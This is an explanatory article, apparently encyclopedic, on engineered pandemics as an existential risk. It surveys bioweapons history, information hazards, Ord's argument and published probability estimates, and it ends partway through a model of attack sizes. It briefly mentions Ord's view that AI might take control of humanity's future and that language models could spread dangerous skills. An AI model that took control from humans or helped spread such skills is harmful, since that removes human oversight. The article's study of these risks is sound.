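# Engineered pandemics as an existential risk, and the case for surveillance or global coordination against them

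## What is an engineered pandemic, and when is it an existential risk?

A pandemic is an outbreak of infectious disease that spreads across most of the world. In an engineered pandemic, people have altered or built the pathogen (the virus or other microbe that causes the disease). They may release it deliberately, as in an attack, or accidentally, as in a laboratory leak. Nobody has yet confirmed that any pandemic was engineered, though the origin of Covid-19 remains in dispute. Some researchers fear that an engineered pandemic could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse or loss of potential from which humanity never recovers. Others think this is far less likely, and in some comparisons their estimates are hundreds of times lower. Proposed remedies range from better disease monitoring to continuous monitoring of everyone, and from voluntary laboratory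 rules to much stronger international institutions.

### Natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks

The deadliest pandemics on record arose naturally. The Black Death killed 20 to 75 million people in the fourteenth century, about a tenth of humanity, and the 1918 influenza killed 50 to 100 million, according to *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Covid-19 has about seven million recorded deaths, but the World Health Organization estimates around fifteen million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone, a figure cited in *For the Good of the Globe*. Estimates for older plagues are even less certain. For the sixth-century plague of Justinian, 80,000 Hours gives six million deaths in the first outbreak, about 3% of the world's people, while *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) puts the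 toll at 25 million, or more than 10%.

The record of laboratory accidents is shorter and patchier. In 1977 an influenza strain appeared that was nearly identical to one from 1950, which suggests it came from a faulty vaccine trial. The last person to die of smallpox caught it from a British laboratory in 1978, a year after the disease had disappeared in nature. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory accidentally released anthrax over a town and killed about 60 people. Nobody tracks laboratory leaks consistently, so their frequency is unknown.

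A pathogen can be released by accident or on purpose, whether or not it was engineered. The 1977 virus seems to have escaped through human error, but it was an old strain that nobody had redesigned. An attacker could use a natural pathogen, and a well-meaning laboratory could lose control of one it had modified. Engineering matters because it may remove a limit that evolution tends to impose. Natural selection favors pathogens that spread, and killing their hosts often limits their spread. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore think the worst conceivable disease is unlikely to arise naturally, but a human designer need not accept the same trade-off.

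80,000 Hours guesses that deliberate misuse is a greater danger overall than accidents, even though a disastrous accident seems more likely than a mass attack because few people want to kill on that scale. But the worst pathogens would probably come from someone who set out to make them, and who could make more than one.

### A scale of severity

Millett and Snyder-Beattie sort biological threats into six overlapping categories, in which the harm rises as the likelihood falls.

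| Category | Deaths | Example of deliberate use |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | Up to tens | Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 (5 deaths) |
| Event | Tens to thousands | Japanese attacks on Chinese towns (on average 330 casualties each) |
| Disaster | Thousands to tens of thousands | A regional outbreak after one Japanese attack (about 30,000 deaths) |
| Crisis | Between a disaster and a global catastrophe | None known |
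| Global catastrophe | About 100 million | None |
| Existential | All of humanity | None |

The historical record of attacks covers only the first three rows of the table. Claims about the likelihood of the last two rest entirely on surveys, models and extrapolation.

Studies define a global catastrophe differently. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's threshold of 100 million deaths is a little over 1% of the roughly eight billion people now alive. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting contest with 169 participants, defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. Williams reports the results in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* A pandemic that killed 200 million people would meet Millett and Snyder-Beattie's definition but fall well short of the XPT's. *For the Good of the Globe* takes a definition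 from Schoch-Spana and colleagues that has no death threshold and covers sudden, extraordinary disasters that governments and the private sector together could not control.

Definitions differ more widely near the top of the scale. The XPT counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained. The forecasting site Metaculus asked about a fall in population of more than 95%, which could leave almost 400 million survivors. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, regardless of how many people survive. Williams lists these forecasts together and warns that they concern slightly different outcomes, but the difference between the XPT and Metaculus thresholds is large.

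### Why extinction and existential catastrophe differ

*The existential risk space of climate change* explains that researchers in the field usually follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life on Earth. A catastrophe that left scattered survivors who could never rebuild would therefore also be existential.

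The two belong together because both would take away humanity's future as well as its present. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimate that extinction would prevent 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> years of life, assuming that ten billion people at a time would otherwise live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species. A disaster that killed most people but allowed a recovery would prevent only a tiny fraction of that, however terrible it was for those who lived through it.

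We cannot tell from a death toll alone whether a pandemic has crossed this line. Societies have recovered from plagues that killed half their members, according to 80,000 Hours. Some Native American peoples lost far more after contact with Europeans. The Western Abenaki, for example, lost 98%. But the rest of the world carried on in these cases, so we can learn little from them about recovery from a global collapse. According to *No Place to Hide?*, a study of how regions might withstand global catastrophes, such a collapse could begin with hospitals failing, essential workers falling ill or dying, and supply chains breaking down. Famine would follow, and the final toll would far exceed the deaths from the disease.

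Nobody knows how often a collapse of that kind would be permanent. In one calculation, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that one in ten attacks killing more than five billion people would eventually lead to extinction. They offer no data for this figure, and none exist. Their paper is also inconsistent about what counts as existential, since it defines the category as total extinction but includes the permanent collapse of civilisation in one of its models.

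### State weapons programmes

States have done most of the work on biological weapons and most of the known killing with them. Millett and Snyder-Beattie draw on histories that record seven state programmes before 1945 and nine between 1945 and 1994. For most of the twentieth century, at least one programme was running. Germany organised the first campaign, a sabotage effort during the First World War. By the end of the Second, France, the Soviet Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and the United States had all had programmes. Carus (2017) notes in *A Short History of Biological Warfare* that the American and Soviet programmes of the Cold War were the largest ever. Most others were small and had only crude means of delivery.

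The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union continued its own after joining the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), as President Boris Yeltsin admitted in January 1992. The treaty has banned such weapons since 1975 but has no system for verifying compliance. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* separates such admissions from allegations, and the claims about present programmes are mostly allegations. In 2024 the US government concluded that Russia and North Korea both maintain offensive programmes, and it repeated the charge against North Korea a year later, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). Russia has accused the United States of biological weapons research, which Washington denies.

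Actual use has been much rarer than preparation. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases between 1915 and 2000, including possible ones. Almost all the known victims were Chinese, mostly civilians, killed by Japanese forces before and during the Second World War. In *The History of Biological Warfare*, Frischknecht puts the century's death toll at several tens of thousands.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had directly tried to develop a weapon capable of threatening humanity as a whole. This is somewhat reassuring, but the archives have large gaps because, as Carus points out, governments destroyed some records and still classify others. The record can also overstate biological weapons use. In *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, Carus (2015) found that some supposed attacks never took place or rest on thin evidence.

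### Terrorists and cults

Biological terrorism has killed very few people. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, found 33 attacks with biological agents in the Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2019. These attacks caused 9 deaths and 806 injuries, and made up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks in the database. Most of the injuries probably came from one case in 1984, when followers of the Rajneesh movement infected more than 750 people in Oregon in an attempt to sway an election.

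Sources differ slightly on the toll of bioterrorism. A 2015 risk assessment by the firm Gryphon Scientific, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie use, lists 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters caused any deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie report 17 infections and five deaths from the letters, while 80,000 Hours reports 22 infections and five deaths. The figures agree if the 17 are the people who fell ill and survived.

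A few groups have wanted to destroy most or all of humanity. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, and a group called R.I.S.E. hoped to protect nature by killing most people. Aum had money, committed staff and years to try, but it still failed to build a biological weapon that could kill on a large scale. Its best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used a chemical nerve agent. It killed 13 people and sickened thousands, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*.

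Analysts have drawn different lessons from that failure. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) concludes that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many commentators had claimed. He also suspects that cults are badly suited to it, because a paranoid and fantasy-prone organisation does not foster sound scientific judgement. In a brief on the same programme, Philipp Bleek stresses that repeated failure did not discourage the cult and that the lack of consequences emboldened it. He reads failed attacks as possible warnings of more successful ones. The two views are compatible, because a determined group that nobody stops can keep trying even if the task is as hard as it was for Aum in the 1990s.

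Some people still want to kill on a large scale. IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Indian investigators charged three men, one of them a doctor, over an alleged plot linked to the Islamic State group. The alleged weapon was ricin, a poison of biological origin that cannot start an epidemic, so the case is evidence of intent to kill many people but not of anyone's ability to cause a pandemic.

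### Two meanings of "surveillance"

"Surveillance" can refer to two kinds of monitoring. Disease surveillance means monitoring for pathogens and outbreaks, for instance through hospital reports and laboratory tests. Surveillance of people means watching what they do, as when police look for another group like Aum. Its most extreme form is universal surveillance, the continuous monitoring of everyone's conduct to prevent an attack.

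Writers on biosecurity use "surveillance" for monitoring both disease and people, often without saying which they mean. Millett and Snyder-Beattie hope that "vastly improved surveillance" of outbreaks might lower the chance of extinction from disease, and later mention "increased surveillance on potential perpetrators". Disease surveillance can detect natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks, but usually only after people have begun to fall ill. Monitoring people might prevent a release altogether, but would intrude much more on privacy and liberty.

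### Dual use and information hazards

Biology is hard to police because much of its knowledge and equipment is dual use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. A study of how a disease spreads can help both vaccine makers and people who want to do harm. Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that no clear line separates a few dangerous facts from many safe ones. Most biological knowledge falls in between, and much of it builds in small steps on published work.

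Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or helps someone cause it. How hazardous a finding is depends partly on who might misuse it. A fact that is useless to a lone terrorist may be valuable to a state with laboratories. If the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, they will probably make an easy discovery themselves, so publishing it adds little risk and helps the defenders. But publishing even an easy discovery may be dangerous when there are many unskilled misusers, because it may help them past an obstacle that would have stopped them.

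Public alarm about biological weapons can encourage others to seek them. When Western powers renounced the weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan took this as a sign that they were worth having. Al-Qaeda began its own programme, which failed, after noticing how much bioterrorism worried the United States. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also has drawbacks. It can slow the response to an emergency, and it keeps well-meaning scientists from learning that a line of work is dangerous.

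Research bodies have started to write down how they weigh the risks of disclosing information. The Meselson Center, a biosecurity group at the American research institute RAND, published its procedure as *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025). Researchers assess a project before it starts, while it runs and when it ends, and score possible harms by probability and impact. Most work goes ahead without restriction. Riskier projects may continue with sensitive details left out of publications, and in rare cases the centre may halt a project.

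Many specialists will state a conclusion about the most extreme risks but decline to publish their reasoning, which leaves an unusual gap in the public evidence. The XPT's organisers kept questions about extinction from pathogens out of the main contest because they feared that written arguments would create information hazards. Participants gave only numerical estimates for those questions, in separate surveys. They did write out and debate their reasoning about a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity.

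## Why do some researchers rank engineered pandemics so high?

The best-known case for a high risk comes from Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Among the threats to humanity's future this century, he puts engineered pandemics behind only artificial intelligence and well ahead of nuclear war, climate change and every natural hazard. Millett and Snyder-Beattie share much of his reasoning, though their own estimates are far lower. The argument has five premises:

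1. Nature alone is very unlikely to wipe out humanity in any one century.
2. Humanity's long survival gives no assurance about dangers that did not exist until recently, including engineered pathogens.
3. People who set out to design a pathogen could make something worse than evolution is likely to produce.
4. A state, a laboratory or a small group may release such a pathogen, and the number of people able to make one is growing.
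5. Defences may not improve as fast as the means of attack.

If all five premises are true, engineered pandemics threaten humanity's future more than natural ones do, but the premises alone don't establish how much more. Only the claim about nature rests on a calculation from long-run data, and the claims about attackers and defences depend heavily on judgement.

### The bound on natural extinction

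*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses humanity's survival so far to estimate the highest plausible yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years and would almost certainly have died out by now if that risk had been high throughout. This reasoning covers all natural hazards, including undiscovered ones.

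If the yearly extinction rate, μ, is constant, the chance of surviving for t years is e<sup>−μt</sup>. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000, it would have had about a one-in-ten chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. Dating humanity's origin earlier gives a tighter bound.

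| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk almost surely below | Yearly risk probably below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

The bounds in the top row come to about 0.7% and 0.1% per century, and the tightest bound in the table to about 1 in 8,700. That is close to Ord's guess of 1 in 10,000 for natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), Ord also defends that guess by pointing out that species typically last about a million years, or 10,000 centuries.

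"One in a million" is the chance of surviving this long if the rate were 1 in 14,000, not the chance that the rate is that high. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate would be less sure that the rate is low than the table suggests, but the other evidence also points to a low rate. The highest extinction rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is about two per million species-years, and *Homo erectus* survived for more than 1.7 million years. Extinction by disease seems especially rare among mammals. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention only one case, a species of rat on Christmas Island.

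A subtler worry is survivorship bias. Only a species that has survived can calculate its odds, so a long history might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test this with four models of how long a species takes to become capable of science. If that step happens by chance at a steady rate, the bias raises their strictest bound by a factor of only about 1.2. This is because, if extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that did develop science would have done so very early and would have short histories.

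The bias becomes severe only if humans would almost never develop science in less than about 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

### Why the bound does not cover new technology

The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk over human history. For almost all of those 200,000 years, nobody had nuclear weapons or could engineer a virus.

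Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use nuclear war to show how easily a new danger could exceed the bound. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 would have been more than four times their most cautious bound. They acknowledge that estimates of human-made risks rely far more on speculation. The survival record is compatible with a high risk from engineered pandemics but isn't evidence for one.

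Natural pandemics fall between natural and human-caused risks because people now help them spread. Before ships crossed the Atlantic, a single outbreak could hardly have reached everyone, whereas a traveller can now carry a virus almost anywhere in about a day. But people today also have antibiotics and quarantine, and news of an outbreak can travel faster than the disease. 80,000 Hours guesses that natural pandemics are becoming more frequent but much less damaging, and that the overall danger is therefore falling.

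Humanity's survival record is still evidence against a high risk of extinction from natural disease today. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' estimates imply that the risk could be as high as 1 in 1,000 per year only if modern conditions had made natural disease at least 14 times more dangerous, and perhaps more than 870 times. Ord accepts this argument. In a passage from *The Precipice* quoted by Thorstad (2023) in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, he concludes that most of the remaining existential risk from natural pandemics comes from a permanent collapse of civilisation.

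The bound is much less informative about collapse, since civilisation has existed for only a small part of human history. Ord still thinks recovery would be likely in most cases. He told Clearer Thinking that civilisation had arisen independently at least five times, which suggests it isn't very hard to start.

### States, laboratories and small groups

Unlike evolution, a person who designs a pathogen might be trying to cause a catastrophe. Ord considers this intent the main reason engineered pandemics are so much more dangerous than natural ones.

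In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord compares three groups that might cause an engineered pandemic. Researchers usually mean no harm. Military programmes want a destructive weapon and have the money to pursue it. A cult might want to kill everyone, but it would have far fewer resources than an army.

A government has little reason to want a weapon that could kill its own people, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that deterrence could push states towards one, particularly if the Biological Weapons Convention broke down. A weak state might want such a weapon to deter invasion, and Ord gives North Korea as a possible example in his interview with the Future of Life Institute. A state that built one only as a threat could still release it by accident or in a war it was losing. This scenario is speculative, and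 it is unclear why a government with nuclear weapons would want a deterrent so much harder to control.

**Laboratories.** Some scientists make pathogens more dangerous to learn how to fight them, which is called gain-of-function research. Even laboratories with strict safety rules have leaks. In 2007 the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease in livestock escaped from a British research site through a badly maintained pipe. The site got its licence back after repairs, and two weeks later it had another leak. Ord thinks researchers should not work on newly enhanced pathogens until there are laboratories from which nothing has ever escaped.

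Ord's view of how much such research adds to the existential risk is less clear. In 2020 he told Wiblin and colleagues that it adds little, because an altered strain would be only somewhat worse than its natural relatives and would still be very unlikely to kill everyone. Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk about how the risks had changed since his book, he named it as one of the sources of extreme pandemics that had worried him most. The two statements are compatible if by extreme pandemics he meant ones that kill millions without threatening humanity's survival, though he doesn't say so.

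Ord guesses that small groups will account for more of the century's risk than states will. He does not think they are the most likely culprits today, since they lack the means, but he worries that biology is getting cheaper and easier. Sequencing the first human genome took a vast international project, but by 2021 a laboratory could do it in under an hour for less than $1,000. He also says that students were using two major genetics breakthroughs in science competitions within about two years of their invention.

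The argument depends on how many people are able to release a catastrophic pathogen, because the danger grows with that number even if people become no more malicious. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would release one if they could. Among 1,000 capable people, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 in 10,000. Among ten million, it is about 63%.

This reasoning assumes that destructive people are as common among the skilled as among everyone else. Years of training and work with colleagues might screen many of them out, though wider access would weaken that screening. The reasoning also depends on what "capable" means, because students who repeat a published technique have not shown that they could build a biological weapon, which Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to do.

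It is also unclear how many people have the motive. The biologist Kevin Esvelt argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours that people who want to destroy all human life are more common than most of us think. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention the Gaia Liberation Front, an environmental group that openly called for human extinction. Ord's main example is Aum Shinrikyo, but Thorstad, a philosopher who thinks the risk is exaggerated, denies that the cult wanted to destroy humanity. There is little evidence of people wanting to kill everyone, rather than wanting to kill on a huge scale.

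### Attack and defence

Millett and Snyder-Beattie fear that defences won't keep pace with increasingly capable attackers. They write that if the cost and skill needed to make advanced biological weapons fall far enough, the world might enter a phase in which offence dominates defence. An attacker can choose when to act and may need to succeed only once. Defenders must prepare for pathogens they have never seen, and they usually cannot start work on a specific vaccine until an outbreak has begun.

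Ord raised a similar worry about nanotechnology when he spoke to Clearer Thinking. He said the world could become very unstable if terrorist groups gained the destructive power that only superpowers have now and attack remained easier than defence.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that the cosmologist Martin Rees, one of the pessimists they cite, gives humanity about a 50% chance of extinction, largely because of such technologies. This seems to overstate his view, since Ord told Lofthouse (2020), in *We're all playing Russian roulette*, that Rees meant any collapse of civilisation, including one from which people recover.

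Technology could also favour the defenders. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think that better diagnosis, vaccines, treatments and disease surveillance could cut the chance of extinction from disease by many orders of magnitude. Ord is especially hopeful about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms. Regular tests of wastewater or airport air might reveal a new pathogen before anyone noticed symptoms. He also wants better filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light to clean indoor air.

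Unlike much other biological research, these measures help defenders without giving attackers new tools. They could work against pathogens that nobody has identified, and they require little of the public. They would also reduce colds and flu, so a government could justify some of the cost even if no engineered pandemic ever came.

Nobody knows which side will gain more. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that their own risk estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, but they don't find this reassuring. If you are 99% sure that a risk is one in a million but think there is a 1% chance that it is one in a hundred, your overall estimate should be about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the figure you consider most likely. The arithmetic is correct, but the result comes almost entirely from the 1% chance given to the higher figure, and a sceptic can reasonably ask what justifies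 that 1%.

### Why Ord ranks engineered pandemics second

Ord argues that humanity's power over nature has grown exponentially, while its wisdom and institutions have improved slowly, if at all. He calls the period since the invention of nuclear weapons "the Precipice" because humanity can now destroy its own future. On this view, the most worrying risks should come from powerful technologies that are still developing, and he names engineered pandemics and AI.

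He ranks nuclear war lower because he knows of no clear way for it to kill everyone. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the people now studying nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, don't suggest that it would lead to extinction. He takes a similar view of climate change. An engineered pathogen could be different because someone might design it to kill everyone.

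Ord ranks AI first because it might take control of the future away from humanity. He gives a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than themselves within a century and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future, which multiply to 10%. He also divides the nuclear risk into the chance of a full-scale war and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential.

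But when Wiblin and colleagues asked why he put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, against 1 in 10,000 for natural ones, he gave no such calculation. He pointed to the low bound on natural risk, the role of intent and the spread of biotechnology. These suggest that the engineered risk is higher than the natural one, but they would also be consistent with a figure of 1 in 300 or 1 in 3,000.

Ord may have deliberately left out some of his reasoning. When asked how much he had held back about the worst possibilities, he answered, "Quite a lot." He worries that replying to sceptics in detail might help an attacker. But he also says that people shouldn't simply trust those who claim to have heard frightening things, and he offers no solution.

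### What has changed since 2020, and the lessons of Covid-19

*The Precipice* came out just as Covid-19 reached Europe and the United States. In his February 2024 talk, Ord judged that the existential risk from pandemics had changed in many ways but in no clear direction overall. He thought language models would help more people acquire dangerous skills, but the new protective technologies encouraged him. He gave no new figure, explaining that his original estimates were rough and none had moved very far.

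Ord thinks Covid-19 exposed serious weaknesses, though he doesn't think it threatened humanity's survival. He had written in his book that people would unite against a clear and present danger, but they did so for a few months before the response split along national and party lines. He also thought the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention performed worse than he had expected. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) similarly argued early in the pandemic that the failure to prepare for Covid-19 was a bad sign for a future with greater risks.

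Many biosecurity specialists had expected governments to spend heavily after a pandemic and then lose interest. Ord complains that even the initial spending was weak in Britain and weaker still in the United States. 80,000 Hours reports that annual US biodefence spending grew from about $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026, which it also considers modest.

Ord was also surprised that the possibility of a laboratory origin for COVID-19 had led to so little change. In 2024, he judged that credible investigations were about evenly split over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. If it had, well-meaning researchers might have caused more than 25 million deaths. Yet gain-of-function research was continuing much as before.

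Sceptics find the same events more reassuring. Thorstad cites evidence that public-health measures in Wuhan and the surrounding Hubei province may have cut cases by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020. He also argues that, for the first time in history, a vaccine ended an ongoing global pandemic. He doubts that even one of 10,000 repeats of Covid-19 would cause an existential catastrophe.

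A reader of his essay objected that this was the wrong comparison. Covid-19 killed far fewer than 5% of the people it infected, so the relevant thought experiment is 10,000 different pandemics, some of them much deadlier. This objection seems right. During Covid-19, societies showed that they can slow a disease and develop a vaccine quickly, but the pandemic did not test whether hospitals, food supplies and public order would hold up against a disease that killed half the people it infected.

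Ord himself counts the COVID-19 vaccines as very good news. Experts had expected to wait at least a couple of years, but several vaccines were ready within one. Other measures, such as distancing and cleaner air, mainly protect people until a vaccine arrives, so faster development shortens the time a society must survive without one.

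## What probabilities have been given, and how were they reached?

Ord's 1 in 30 is the best-known estimate of the existential risk from engineered pandemics, and one of the highest. The lowest published figure is about 20,000 times smaller. Some researchers asked experts or forecasters to estimate the risk, and others calculated it from accident rates or extrapolated from past attacks. All of them had to guess how often a terrible pandemic would end in extinction or permanent collapse, and much of the disagreement comes from that guess.

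The oldest figure considered here comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a survey of participants at an Oxford conference. *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) collected estimates for twelve threats on behalf of the Global Challenges Foundation. Millett and Snyder-Beattie published three models in 2017. Aird (2020) gathered dozens of figures in an online database, including one from James Fodor, a critic who thought Ord's estimates were far too high. Williams compares forecasts from the 2022 XPT tournament with earlier ones, including Metaculus's.

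### Putting the estimates on one scale

Some of these figures are risks per year, while others cover 80 or 100 years. If the risk in each year is p, the chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

For a risk of 1% a year, Pamlin and Armstrong calculate a 63.4% chance over a century. Multiplying 1% by 100 would give 100%, because it counts a century with two disasters twice. Multiplication is accurate enough when the yearly risk is tiny, because two disasters in the same century are then very unlikely. For example, a risk of 1.4 in a million per year comes to about 0.014% per century.

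The formula also works in reverse. A 2% chance between 2008 and 2100 is equivalent to about 0.022% a year for 92 years, or 2.2% over a full century. The last column of the table shows every estimate converted this way.

| Source | Year | Outcome | Horizon | Method | Published figure | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic | By 2120 | Personal judgement | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
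| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Extinction from an engineered pandemic | By 2100 | Median of an informal survey | 2% | 2.2% |
| XPT biorisk experts | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left after an engineered pathogen | By 2100 | Median of 7 people | 1% | 1.3% |
| Metaculus | 2021 | Population falls by more than 95% from a biological cause | By 2100 | Forecasts by users of the site | 0.17% | 0.22% |
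| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Model 3, terrorism | 2017 | Extinction | One year | Extrapolation from past attacks | 1.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 0.014% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left after an engineered pathogen | By 2100 | Median of 73 people | 0.01% | 0.013% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 2015 | Extinction or permanent collapse from synthetic biology | 100 years | Collected from existing estimates | 0.01% | 0.01% |
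| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Model 3, warfare | 2017 | Extinction | One year | Extrapolation from past wars | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.005% |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Model 2 | 2017 | Existential catastrophe from pathogen research | One year | Accident rate times assumed multipliers | 1.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> to 8 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Fodor | 2020 | Extinction from an engineered pandemic | 100 years | Personal estimate in reply to Ord | 0.0002% | 0.0002% |

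The conversion assumes a constant annual risk, which is doubtful when biotechnology is changing so fast. But it raises the estimates that stop at 2100 by less than 30%, so the choice of end date explains very little of such a wide spread.

Williams's comparison gives slightly different figures for some of the same sources, such as 2.05% for the 2008 survey and 1.01% for the XPT experts. Those figures include the risk from natural pandemics, which adds almost nothing to the totals.

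### Estimates based on judgement

Ord's figure covers permanent collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. He says that his numbers show only the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For engineered pandemics, that gives a range from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10.

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird finds even this range surprisingly narrow. He suspects people may still be unsure of the order of magnitude after a decade of study. A reader replied that the range describes only how far new information might move Ord's opinion. Nobody can check whether the opinion is accurate, because there are too few such events to test him on.

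The 2008 survey is more informative than its headline figure suggests, because Sandberg and Bostrom asked about smaller disasters too. The participants' median answers were:

| Worst pandemic before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Natural | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The participants thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but that an engineered pandemic was 40 times as likely as a natural one to kill everyone. Their median estimates imply that one in five engineered pandemics that kill a billion people would go on to cause extinction, compared with one in a hundred natural ones. This fits Ord's argument about intent, but it is only the participants' opinion.

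Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to treat the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, but some people may have left a blank because they thought the risk was zero, and excluding those answers would push the medians up. The participants had also chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, and nobody had first tested how well they estimated probabilities.

Pamlin and Armstrong use "infinite impact" to mean the end of all human life or a collapse of civilisation into great suffering with no recovery. An event crosses their "infinite threshold" if it is bad enough to start a chain of events that might lead to infinite impact. For pandemics in general, they put the chance of crossing the threshold at 5% over 100 years and the chance of infinite impact at 0.0001%.

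These numbers imply that only one in 50,000 such pandemics would end in extinction or permanent collapse. For nuclear war, the same comparison gives one in 1,000. Pamlin and Armstrong explain that a pandemic would leave buildings, machinery and ecosystems intact, so survivors would have more to rebuild with. They call their figures placeholders, and they found very few existing estimates for a pandemic that kills two billion people or more.

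Pamlin and Armstrong treat synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological systems, as a separate threat. It is the closest of their categories to engineered pandemics. Williams later cited their probability for it as 0.01%, but Aird's later database lists it as 0.0001%. Their summary chart shows 0.0001% only once, apparently for pandemics in general, so Williams's figure is probably correct.

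### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three models

Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted to compare the value of preventing extinction with that of other biosecurity work, and for this they needed a probability.

Model 1 is the 2008 survey, so it adds no new evidence. The calculations based on it use a range of 0.05% to 2%. The lower number is the survey's median for natural pandemics, and only the upper one concerns engineered pandemics.

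**Model 2** starts with research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In its 2015 assessment, Gryphon Scientific estimated that accidents in the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie then make three adjustments:

- They double the figure, because Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents.
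- They multiply it by four, on the assumption that the United States does a quarter of the world's relevant research.
- They multiply it by 1 in 10,000, their guess at the chance that such a pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe.

The first two steps raise the range eightfold, to between 0.016% and 0.8% a year. Over a century, the chance of at least one such pandemic would be 1.6% at the lower end and about 55% at the upper end. The last step brings the existential risk down to between 1.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup> and 8 × 10<sup>−7</sup> a year.

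Gryphon's accident rate comes from a detailed assessment, though it spans a factor of 50. The American share of research is an assumption. The 1 in 10,000 figure is a guess that Millett and Snyder-Beattie call "somewhat arbitrary", and the result depends directly on it. If it were 1 in 100 instead, the top of the range would be 0.8% per century, not far below the XPT experts' 1.3%.

They meant the guess to be very cautious. Gryphon had estimated that an escaped natural influenza strain could kill between 4 million and 80 million people, and other researchers had suggested that a modified strain could kill up to a billion. Some definitions would count either outcome as a global catastrophe, but even a billion deaths would leave most of humanity alive.

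**Model 3** extrapolates from the size of past attacks. Earlier researchers had found that attacks with more victims are rarer, in a pattern called a power law. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, the chance that an attack kills more than x people is roughly x<sup>−0.5</sup>. Each tenfold increase in deaths therefore makes an attack about a third as likely, whatever the starting number.

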